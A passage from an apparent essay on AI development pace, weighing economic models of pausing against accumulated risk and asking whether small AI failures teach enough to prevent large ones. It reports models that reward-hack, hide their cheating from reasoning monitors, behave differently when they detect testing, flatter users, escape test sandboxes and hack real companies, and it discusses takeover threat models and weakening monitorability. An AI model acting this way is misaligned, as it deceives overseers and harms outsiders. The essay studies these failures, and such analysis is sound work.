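Learning is also harder to arrange when several countries are involved. Gans's model has one planner, but he points out that each country can learn from what happens in the others, which usually leads to too little experimentation. If every country had waited on thalidomide as the United States did, none would have found out about the birth defects. Competition for markets or military advantage instead pushes countries to move too fast, and none of these models shows which effect would be stronger for AI.

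All of the models also depend on people being able to see the harms. If the trial in the worked example exposed a real danger only half the time, its value would fall from 7.69 to about 5.67. If it never exposed the danger, the trial would be worth 3.64, less than going ahead in full. Leaded petrol was close to that second case for decades. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the firm may know more than the regulator, but it can't falsify or suppress what the regulator sees. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that harms may be hard to measure and to trace to a particular AI system, and they consider this a reason to rely more on rules before release than on damages afterwards. But their own rule also depends on testing that reveals something about the harms.

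A period without disaster is evidence of safety only if a dangerous technology would have had a fair chance of causing one by then. Acemoglu and Lensman meet this condition by assuming a steady risk of disaster from the beginning. If a danger appears only once a technology passes some level of capability, years without disaster below that level provide little evidence about it, and the growing confidence that speeds up adoption in their model would be a mistake. Their model also measures damage in lost output, whereas growth models by Charles Jones and by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner deal with extinction directly.

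### The 2023 letter in hindsight

Koh and Sanguanmoo argue for speed limits, but they say the 2023 letter "seems premature" in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal about the benefits and dangers from continued scaling. They add that AI may still be some way from warranting any policy action. Their adaptive limit would presumably have allowed much of the scaling that followed the letter.

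Their second reason is the better one. A good outcome by itself is weak evidence that a risk was worth taking. In the worked example, immediate full use turns out well nine times in ten, even when waiting would have been worth twice as much. But if people learned things from later models that they could not have learned from six more months with GPT-4, that supports Gans's assumption about where the information comes from over the assumption that time alone is enough.

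A short pause, on the other hand, can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to teach people much. If a period in the worked example lasts a year, a six-month delay reduces the value of full use from 4 to about 3.8, so the delay is worthwhile if it has more than about a 4% chance of revealing the truth. The example's numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out what rivals might do during the pause. Still, it suggests that critics of the letter need to show that the pause would have taught people almost nothing, or that it would have sacrificed much more than half a year of benefits.

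Koh and Sanguanmoo made their judgement in June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The letter had called for greater confidence in the safety of systems with larger possible effects, which is close to how an adaptive limit works.

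## Whether slowing down lowers total risk

Delaying a new technology can itself be dangerous. While people wait to learn more about it, they still live with nuclear weapons, the possibility of engineered diseases and other existing threats, some of which the technology might have reduced. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment firm, writes that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety", a line quoted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*. Deutsch's argument against halting progress leads to the same conclusion.

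### The cliff and the river

Suppose a family lives under an unstable cliff and can leave only by crossing a flooded river. The danger from the cliff grows with every night they stay, which makes it an accumulating risk, like the yearly chance of nuclear war. The river is a transition risk because they face it only once, when they cross. Launching the first superintelligence may also carry a transition risk. The family can make the crossing safer by waiting for the water to fall, but that means spending more nights under the cliff. Bostrom introduced the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord later used the term "transition risk".

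In an example with invented numbers, launching a superintelligence today carries a 10% risk of extinction, and each year of safety research cuts the remaining risk by a twentieth. All other existential risks total 0.1% a year, and a successful launch would end them. The first year of delay lowers the launch risk by 0.5 percentage points and adds only 0.1 points of background risk. Each further year of delay lowers the launch risk by less. After about 31 years the launch risk is down to 2%, so another year would lower it by 0.1 points, the same amount that background risk would add.

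| Delay | Transition risk at launch | Total risk, background 0.1% a year | Total risk, background 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 years | 6.0% | 6.9% | 10.6% |
| 31 years | 2.0% | 5.0% | 16.1% |
| 60 years | 0.5% | 6.3% | 26.3% |
| 100 years | 0.1% | 9.6% | 39.5% |

With the lower background risk, a 31-year delay halves total risk, and waiting would have to last more than a century before it left people worse off than launching at once. With the higher background risk, the best delay is about two years, which lowers total risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

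The pace of safety research matters just as much. If research lowered the transition risk by only a hundredth each year, waiting would gain almost nothing even at the lower background risk. The example also assumes that a successful launch removes the other dangers. If those dangers remained, people would face them whether or not they waited, so they should wait as long as the transition kept getting safer. Binder, whose model weighs the same two risks, was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few percent.

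The table counts only extinction, not deaths from other causes in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, a figure central to Bostrom's case against long delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). At that rate nearly two billion people would die in 31 years, and a superintelligence might have saved many of them.

### Growing out of danger

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Trammell and Aschenbrenner first consider only risk that accumulates over time. In their model, the yearly chance of catastrophe depends on how advanced technology is. Each level of technology therefore adds to the total its yearly risk multiplied by the years society spends at that level, and faster development shortens the time spent at every level.

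Suppose a society must pass through three stages, with yearly risks of catastrophe of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.1%, before it is safe. If each stage lasts 50 years, the society has about a 78% chance of getting through. If it develops twice as fast, the chance rises to 88%. A society that stayed at the first stage forever would face as much total risk as the slow one after 250 years, and its total risk would keep rising until catastrophe was practically certain.

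But the benefit of speed can take a long time to appear. After 50 years, the fast society in this example has faced twice as much risk as the slow one, because it has already been through the most dangerous stage. People who care mainly about their own lifetimes could reasonably prefer to go slowly.

The argument also depends on the danger eventually falling. If it never does, catastrophe is certain however fast technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the danger may fall because safety is a luxury. Poor people have urgent uses for their money and accept risks that richer people would pay to avoid. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption does them less good, and the life they might risk for it becomes more valuable.

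Economists use a number called γ (gamma) to describe how fast extra consumption loses value. When someone's consumption doubles, another dollar becomes worth 2^γ times less to them. Its value halves if γ is 1 and falls to a quarter if γ is 2.

A planner in the model decides how much consumption to give up for safety. At first the planner gives up nothing, and the risk rises as technology advances. Once society is rich enough, the planner gives up a growing share, and the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the pattern in which pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls when it can afford to clean up. If γ is 1.5, the risk eventually halves each time consumption quadruples, fast enough to leave a chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, the risk falls too slowly or settles at a constant level, and catastrophe is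 certain in the long run even under the best policy.

In their illustration, γ is 1.5, technology improves by 2% a year, and today's risk is 0.1% a year. With these values, the risk peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival. Suddenly gaining ten years' worth of technological progress would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

This is a small gain for a decade of progress, and it suggests that a temporary halt would add little risk. Ten years at a standstill would add about one percentage point at today's rate. The halt would offset that increase if it lowered a one-off risk from AI from 10% to 9%. The model is a strong argument against permanent stagnation but a weak one against a pause.

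### When faster growth adds to the danger

The result holds when all technology speeds up together. Suppose instead that safeguards improve with the square of time, at a pace nobody can change, and that risk equals the power of dangerous technology divided by the strength of the safeguards. Humanity may survive if that power grows with the square root of time, but catastrophe becomes certain if someone speeds it up to grow with time to the power of 1.5. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more general version of this example. They accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may do more good than changing the pace of research as a whole. Proposals to pause AI are selective in the same way, so the model doesn't refute them. A critic of a pause would have to show that AI in particular advances safeguards at least as fast as it advances dangers.

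The planner is also much wiser than any real government. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft, one commenter objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. If so, growth alone won't bring safety. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, likewise note that a lack of coordination could prevent the shift towards safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that even imperfect policy may respond to rising wealth, so slower growth is safer only if policy is very bad for a long time.

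Some dangers may be too hard to defend against, however much a society spends. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) expects that continued discovery under present institutions will probably turn up "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple ways for a small group to cause a catastrophe. For some of these, such as an easily made self-replicating machine, he thinks the only protection might be to stop the research that leads there. The model excludes such dangers because it assumes that a growing society can always lower its risk without consuming less than before.

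Faster growth can also raise total risk when the risk comes from developing technologies rather than from having them. If doubling the pace of research doubles the yearly risk, total risk stays the same, because the research takes half as many years. If the yearly risk more than doubles, perhaps because people have no time to learn from one experiment before starting the next, total risk rises. Rich societies may offset this by spending more on protection, especially on measures that guard against the dangers of many experiments at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases. But if all the risk comes from developing technologies, stopping development altogether is the safest choice.

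In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". That rate could still be lower than the present one, and the paper says that it may be finite. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, quotes the passage about a finite rate but overstates the conclusion, taking the paper to mean that when danger exists, only speed reduces exposure to it.

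### How much risk is prosperity worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extra risk of extinction people might accept in return for a better life. In the simpler of his two models, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, six times the average person's yearly consumption. A 1% chance of losing that year is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, so the 10% gain is worth the risk. At a 2% chance, the loss would be equivalent to 12%, and people should not use the AI at all.

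As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and they should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If γ is 1, this takes 40 years, by which time consumption has grown to 55 times its starting level and people have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up by 57% and the total risk of extinction is 4%.

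The second model has a single gamble at the start. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth taking for three possible prizes.

| γ | 10% growth a year | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth, and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even unlimited wealth is worth only a 7.1% risk, because there is a ceiling on how good consumption can make life. In Jones's units, life today is worth 6 and the ceiling is 7, so someone who expected no other improvement would accept a risk of up to one in seven to reach it. But ordinary growth of 2% a year will bring people closer to the ceiling anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to one in 14.

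This ceiling does not apply to longer life. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people can weigh those extra years directly against the years they might lose. At a γ of 1.5, the value in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, Jones's formula gives an acceptable risk of about 10% without the medical gain and 34% with it. Most of the case for accepting a large risk therefore depends on what AI would do for medicine. If doctors would halve the death rate within a few decades anyway, only the gain from halving it sooner should count as a benefit of AI.

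Concern for future generations can either lower or raise the risk of extinction worth accepting. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, someone who gives the distant future almost as much weight as the present should accept hardly any risk. If it does, Jones finds that the same person might accept a risk of 90%, because all later generations would live longer too. These results assume that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree. They also compare using AI with never using it, but Jones notes that it may be better to wait until safety research has reduced the risk.

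### Future generations or people now alive

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that the galaxies near our own could support so many people that every second of delay in settling them loses at least ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom nevertheless concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a few years or decades of that time, whereas extinction loses all of it. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

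If that is right, a planner can judge a delay almost entirely by its effect on total risk, and should wait the full 31 years in the worked example.

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes that reducing risk has astronomical value, in a paper summarised by Harris (2023) in *Summary*. If humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction every century, it can expect to survive about four more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to five, a gain of one century rather than billions of years. Bostrom's argument depends on the risk falling steeply at some point, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner try to explain such a fall with their model.

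Bostrom's 2003 paper also includes a case for speed. On a "person-affecting" view, what matters is how things go for people who already exist, and it is no loss if possible people never come to exist. Extinction is then bad mainly because it would cut short the lives of people now alive. Bostrom wrote that someone with this view should put more emphasis on speed, because those people could die of old age before the benefits arrived.

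In 2026 he applied this to superintelligence, which he compared to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then give people longer lives on average than never launching it, as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%.

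Waiting for a safer launch is often better than launching now or never launching. Under Bostrom's formula, if the risk falls by 5% a year, waiting is worthwhile only when the starting risk is above about 32%. The best delay is nearly nine years at a starting risk of 50% and 18 years at 80%. Discounting future years by 3% lowers the threshold to about 23%.

The formula probably overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day amount to about 0.8% of the world's population a year. If the undiscounted formula uses 0.8% instead, waiting becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 12%. The 2.5% rate is more realistic for long delays, because the people now alive will grow old.

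Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's analysis counts only people alive today. He argues that many of them care about future generations, so an analysis that ignores those generations also ignores the wishes of the people it is meant to serve. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. In the forum discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view is not the one he would endorse all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. According to an introductory note to the paper, he had also planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk, but set this aside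 for later work that "might never get done".

In the worked example, with its 10% transition risk and 0.1% background risk, the best delay under a mixed view depends on how much weight future generations get. At today's death rate, someone who counts only people now alive should launch at once. Someone who gives all future generations together the same weight as the present one should wait about three years. With ten times that weight, the best delay is a little over 20 years. Someone can therefore favour a substantial delay without counting trillions of possible people, provided they care about more than those already living.

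Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, it's best to hurry until developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, then wait a few months or years before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to advance fastest in the first weeks or months after such a system exists, because developers can then study the system itself. A pause at that point would therefore add more safety per year of delay than a pause now, and an early pause that seemed pointless could make people less willing to stop later. This plan requires developers who are able to stop at that point. A company with a long lead could do so alone, but Bostrom judges that whoever is ahead now leads by only a few months.

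## Whether small AI failures teach enough to prevent large ones

Bostrom expects developers to learn most about safety from a system that is nearly superintelligent but not yet fully in use. These lessons will protect people only if they still hold once the system is more powerful. Hardly anyone in this dispute thinks that lessons from weaker or safer systems transfer perfectly to stronger ones or not at all, so the disagreement is about whether people will learn enough.

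Developers could learn from small failures how to fix nearly all of a superintelligence's dangerous faults and still face a high risk of catastrophe. A small difference in how many faults appear in weaker systems can also change that risk greatly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a superintelligence would have 100 dangerous faults, each with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe unless fixed. If developers learned nothing in advance, catastrophe would be practically certain. If 95 of the faults appeared in weaker systems and developers fixed them, the risk would fall to about 41%. If 99 appeared and were fixed, it would fall to 10%.

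### Failures that people survive

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, shares many of Yudkowsky's fears. He thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and he agrees that people must get the first critical try right. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's list, he complains that Yudkowsky often goes from this to claiming that nobody can learn anything from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano expects researchers to get plenty of feedback about what works, as they do in other fields. He worries more about institutions, because a company can build a stronger system without solving the problems it found in a weaker one.

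In "On First Critical Tries in AI Alignment" (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith places the critical try at the point when AI systems could first take over if they tried. Until then, people survive their failures and can learn from them, and they might even catch an AI attempting a takeover. Carlsmith also thinks people should try to prevent any single system from ever being in a position to take over, which would avoid this kind of critical try. Many systems could still take over together, by coordinating or by seeking power at about the same time.

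The researcher Sam Marks pointed out in a comment on Christiano's reply that AI systems may also start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to correct them. One reader of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay made a more general case for hope. If misbehaviour appears early, researchers can study it, though what they learn may not transfer. If it appears late, they can first get a lot of useful work out of earlier systems, including work on safety. This is a good argument, but it leaves out faults that are present early and stay hidden. Researchers could not study these faults, and they would trust work from the faulty systems that they shouldn't.

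Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that behavior at low stakes predicts behavior at high stakes when they expect owners to catch a system that misreads orders before trusting it with power. That works well against incompetence, but a capable system might understand its orders and obey them only because it is weak or being watched. Its good record would then not show how it would behave with more power or without supervision.

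Developers already face a mild version of this problem. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed Google's safety report on the model of that name. The model did well on everyday problems such as hallucinations, but it was also much better than earlier models at recognising tests. Mowshowitz quotes reasoning in which the model decides against hijacking a compiler because it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The decision was right, but the reason for it might not apply when no researcher is watching. Mowshowitz found mixed evidence on how much the model's awareness of tests affected its results.

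### How far misbehaviour spreads

In *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Scott Alexander compares two experiments on whether bad behaviour in one setting carries over to others. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write code with security holes. The model then behaved worse in general. It advised a bored user to try expired medicines, suggested theft and violence as ways to make money, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Researchers call this "emergent misalignment".

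In August 2026 Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude, which they called Hacker Opus, on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. It cheated and hacked readily on graded tasks, and did so in a simulation of the conditions in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. But it was no worse than the ordinary model on tests that had nothing to do with hacking or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the open internet. When the researchers told it that it would get a grade and made the grader clearly visible, they could get it to do both.

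Small failures would be excellent warnings if bad behaviour always spread as widely as it did in 2025, because a serious fault would show up almost everywhere. Hacker Opus is a more worrying case for trial and error, because a tester could have held thousands of ordinary conversations with it and found nothing wrong. Anthropic's researchers had a good idea where to look because they had deliberately trained the fault into the model.

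This fault may be getting rarer. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Hacker Opus only partly supports the headline's claim that small failures point to larger ones, since the cheating carried over to serious matters when the model expected a grade.

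### Releasing systems in order to learn

OpenAI's strategy of iterative deployment is to release gradually stronger AI systems and learn from each how to handle the next. This depends on much of what is learned carrying over to stronger systems. In "Planning for AGI and Beyond" (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had to keep learning by deploying less powerful versions of the technology, to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after a release had gone wrong, makes the same case on a smaller scale. It concedes that tests before a launch will not catch everything, and adds that "real-world use helps us spot problems" that are subtle or new.

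OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such a model partly by giving it prompts, scoring its answers, and adjusting it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the use of memory and included more recent data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI tentatively concluded that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting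 sycophancy.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and then in a trial with a small number of users, who liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were thinking of its tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's researchers had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests before the launch measured it. The company launched the update because the results were good, despite the testers' vague unease.

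The user trial was the kind of small experiment that does well in the economists' models. It failed because OpenAI was judging the update largely by whether users liked it, and the update's fault was that training had made it too good at getting users to like it. A larger trial of the same kind would probably have led OpenAI to the same wrong conclusion with more confidence.

Users' public complaints exposed the fault within days. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began to restore the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. Afterwards OpenAI started adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process, and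 it promised to block launches over faults such as deception even when other metrics looked good.

OpenAI reversed the release within five days, which few regulators could have matched. It could act so quickly because ordinary people could recognise the harm, the model ran on computers the company controlled, and nothing in the model resisted the change. Milder flattery might have lasted much longer. If a system had misbehaved only when it predicted that nobody would notice, users would have had little to complain about.

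The most alarming failures of 2026 came from internal models, not public releases. Many of the known security incidents involved models that OpenAI never meant to release, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. A company can therefore learn a lot without iterative deployment, but a model can also harm outsiders who have never heard of it.

### Removing a fault or hiding it

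Correcting a small failure can make the next one harder to detect. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

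The run was small and did not contribute to any product, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the penalty had no such effect, and the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

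If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of hacks, a model that started with 100 hacks, 11 of them silent, ended with 126, about 46 of them silent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was more than half solved, even though hacks had become more common and silent ones had roughly quadrupled.

Google learned this from a mistake that hurt nobody, and it cites the result as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. This is trial and error working much as Christiano expects. But the lesson is less reassuring, because developers who train away every visible fault may be left with hidden ones.

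*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that corrections do transfer. It tested whether AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 could train ten well-known failures out of small open models. The ten included deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, write it up, train the model for about half an hour and score it on three to five safety tests.

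For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which falls to zero if even one score does not improve. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score 0, although its ordinary average would be 53%. This made it hard to do well by exploiting the quirks of a single test.

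The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on tests the agents had never seen, in nearly all of the simulated conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When agents worked against only one test, their methods did not work on other tests. The variety of failures that people study may therefore matter as much as the number.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so this kind of correction could become cheap and plentiful.

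It is unclear how far the result extends. The original target models were small, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In an early trial, agents trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, and after about 2,400 examples it came close to the finished version's safety scores. Even there, Chen and colleagues measured only the ten failures, all of which researchers already knew how to test for. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38. Some resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, and some hid a forbidden step, such as using data from the tests. The researchers excluded those runs, but any cheating they missed would remain in the results.

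Much safety research is harder to check than a test score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI agents doing this research might produce convincing work with serious mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage anything. People who trusted a mistaken solution would build the next system with confidence, whereas they could at least decide not to build it if they knew they had no solution.

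Failures are also getting harder to notice. Developers use monitors, which are often AI models themselves, to watch what an agent does and read its reasoning. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch misbehaviour were weakening, some faster than expected. If that continues, a year with no detected failures will be weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

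### The climber and the chalk

A few philosophers have argued that preventing small failures is itself dangerous. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk is a safety device, but it will not prevent the fall. It will only let her fall from higher up, so a friend should refuse. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

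1. A safety failure is certain to happen. (They count an event as a failure if it directly kills at least 10,000 people.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things will be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not take safety measures with AI. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to say which premise is false. They do not object to sterilising surgical instruments, since clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

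The easiest premise to doubt is that failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues defend it by arguing that the possible harm from AI may grow without limit, so safety would have to come ever closer to perfection, even though it always depends on fallible people and devices. They add that precision is harder than destruction. Hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye takes great skill, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. Even if safety measures kept pace with the dangers on average, they would sometimes fall behind.

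These are good reasons to expect trouble, but they don't make it certain. Developers could survive an endless series of risks without ever being perfect if the risks fell fast enough. People could also stop making AI more powerful.

Another weakness of the argument is that it considers the size of the first failure and not the total harm. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first attack a bigger one, but they agree that people should still save it if the other attacks will happen regardless. Likewise, letting a small AI failure happen does good only if it helps prevent a larger one.

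Suppose a small failure would kill 10,000 people and a later, larger one would kill 100 million. With safety measures, the small failure does not happen, and there is a chance *r* that the measures prevent the large one too. Without them, the small failure happens, and there is a chance *q* that the shock leads people to prevent the large one. The expected deaths are

with safety measures: (1 − *r*) × 100 million;

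without safety measures: 10,000 + (1 − *q*) × 100 million.

If safety measures can only postpone the large failure, as the argument assumes, *r* is zero, and letting the small failure happen is better whenever *q* is more than one in 10,000. That low threshold makes the argument stronger than it first looks, given its assumptions. But if safety measures had a 20% chance of preventing the large failure and the shock of a small one had a 10% chance, expected deaths would be 80 million with the measures and about 90 million without them. The case for safety measures therefore depends on whether they are more likely than a shocking accident to prevent the large failure.

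Some measures resemble the climber's chalk. A penalty that leads a model to stop mentioning its cheating removes the small failures people would have noticed but leaves their cause in place. Cappelen and colleagues also warn that AI which seems safe may attract more money and so bring dangerous systems sooner. But they accept that fixing handles to the rock might be a good idea, because the climber could grab one as she slipped. Monitoring and incident reports help in another way, by letting people learn from small failures before a large one happens.

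Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people would learn enough from one failure to prevent the next. This undercuts their case, because if *q* is tiny, there is little to gain from letting an accident happen. They answer that the reasoning applies to each climb separately, so every fall without chalk is from a low height. But a climber starts again from the ground, whereas AI developers can resume where they left off after a failure.

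### Would an accident bring restraint?

Christiano is not confident that small failures would teach enough. He wrote in 2022 that there is not necessarily any "fire alarm" for dangerous AI, and that even if everyone agreed about the risk, the world might well respond in a totally unproductive way. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence, although they were far smaller than the disasters in the climber argument.

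People can learn from an accident only after someone notices it. In May 2026 the testing company Irregular gave Google's Gemini an exercise in stealing information from a fictional company. Three times, the fictional company shared its name with a real one, and Gemini got onto the internet and broke into the real company's network, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*. Google says the model stopped in all three cases. But Google heard about them only in late July, TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports. By then Irregular had tested models from Anthropic and Meta, and the same problem had let them out of the test environment too.

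Some organisations did become more cautious once they knew what had happened. AISI reported in August that agents in one of its own hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its most dangerous cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most of the testing could resume.

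OpenAI paused training on its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions, Mint reports. It also cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor in internal tests. The model was less honest about what it had done and would continue tasks without asking permission. The Standard's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". In this case, safety tests worked as a warning and led OpenAI to hold back, even though doing so was costly.

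Not everyone showed restraint. Google soon launched Gemini 4 Argon, at first only to governments and trusted partners. It matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index of AI performance at 60% of the cost per task, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. Altman and Amodei called for slower development, and members of Congress debated several bills. But President Trump called fears about AI safety a "hoax" and said development could not slow down because "whoever wins AI, wins!" Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wanted companies to develop AI as fast as they could and pause if they felt things were out of control.

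Most of the fixes after these incidents were to the controls around the AI, such as stricter limits on internet access and faster monitoring. The NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, had asked for real-time oversight of this kind, warning that detecting incidents after the fact would not be enough. These fixes are worth making, but their lessons will apply to a stronger system only as long as the controls can contain it.

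People can also learn the right lesson and not act on it. During tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983, Soviet engineers found that inserting the control rods, which should shut a reactor down, could briefly increase its power. The designers told the other plants with reactors of the same type, but nobody changed the rods until after one of those reactors exploded at Chernobyl in 1986.

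Larger accidents have brought more restraint, though not always quickly. Congress tightened American drug law within a year of thalidomide's withdrawal in West Germany. But the nuclear test-ban treaty came nine years after the Castle Bravo test, and AI could change a lot in nine years.

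## Whether society can respond in time

People can correct a technology's faults only if they notice and repair the harm faster than it spreads. Somebody has to detect the harm, those in charge have to agree on what to do, somebody has to build a remedy, and everyone exposed has to adopt it. A delay at any of these stages can make the response fail. For decades nobody measured what leaded petrol was doing to children. Soviet engineers detected the fault in their control rods three years before the Chernobyl accident, but nobody had changed the rods by the time it happened.

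Suppose a new kind of cyberattack has hit 100 organisations and the number doubles every week (these figures are invented). Detection takes two weeks, agreement one, building a fix three and installing it four. If the fix does nothing until everyone has it, the attack reaches about 102,000 organisations in those ten weeks. Saving a week at any of the four stages halves the total, so faster installation helps as much as earlier detection. If the number of victims doubled only every ten weeks, the total after the same ten weeks would be only 200. In general, harm with a doubling time of *D* grows by a factor of 2 to the power *T*/*D* during a response that takes time *T*.

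### Slow adopters and fast attackers

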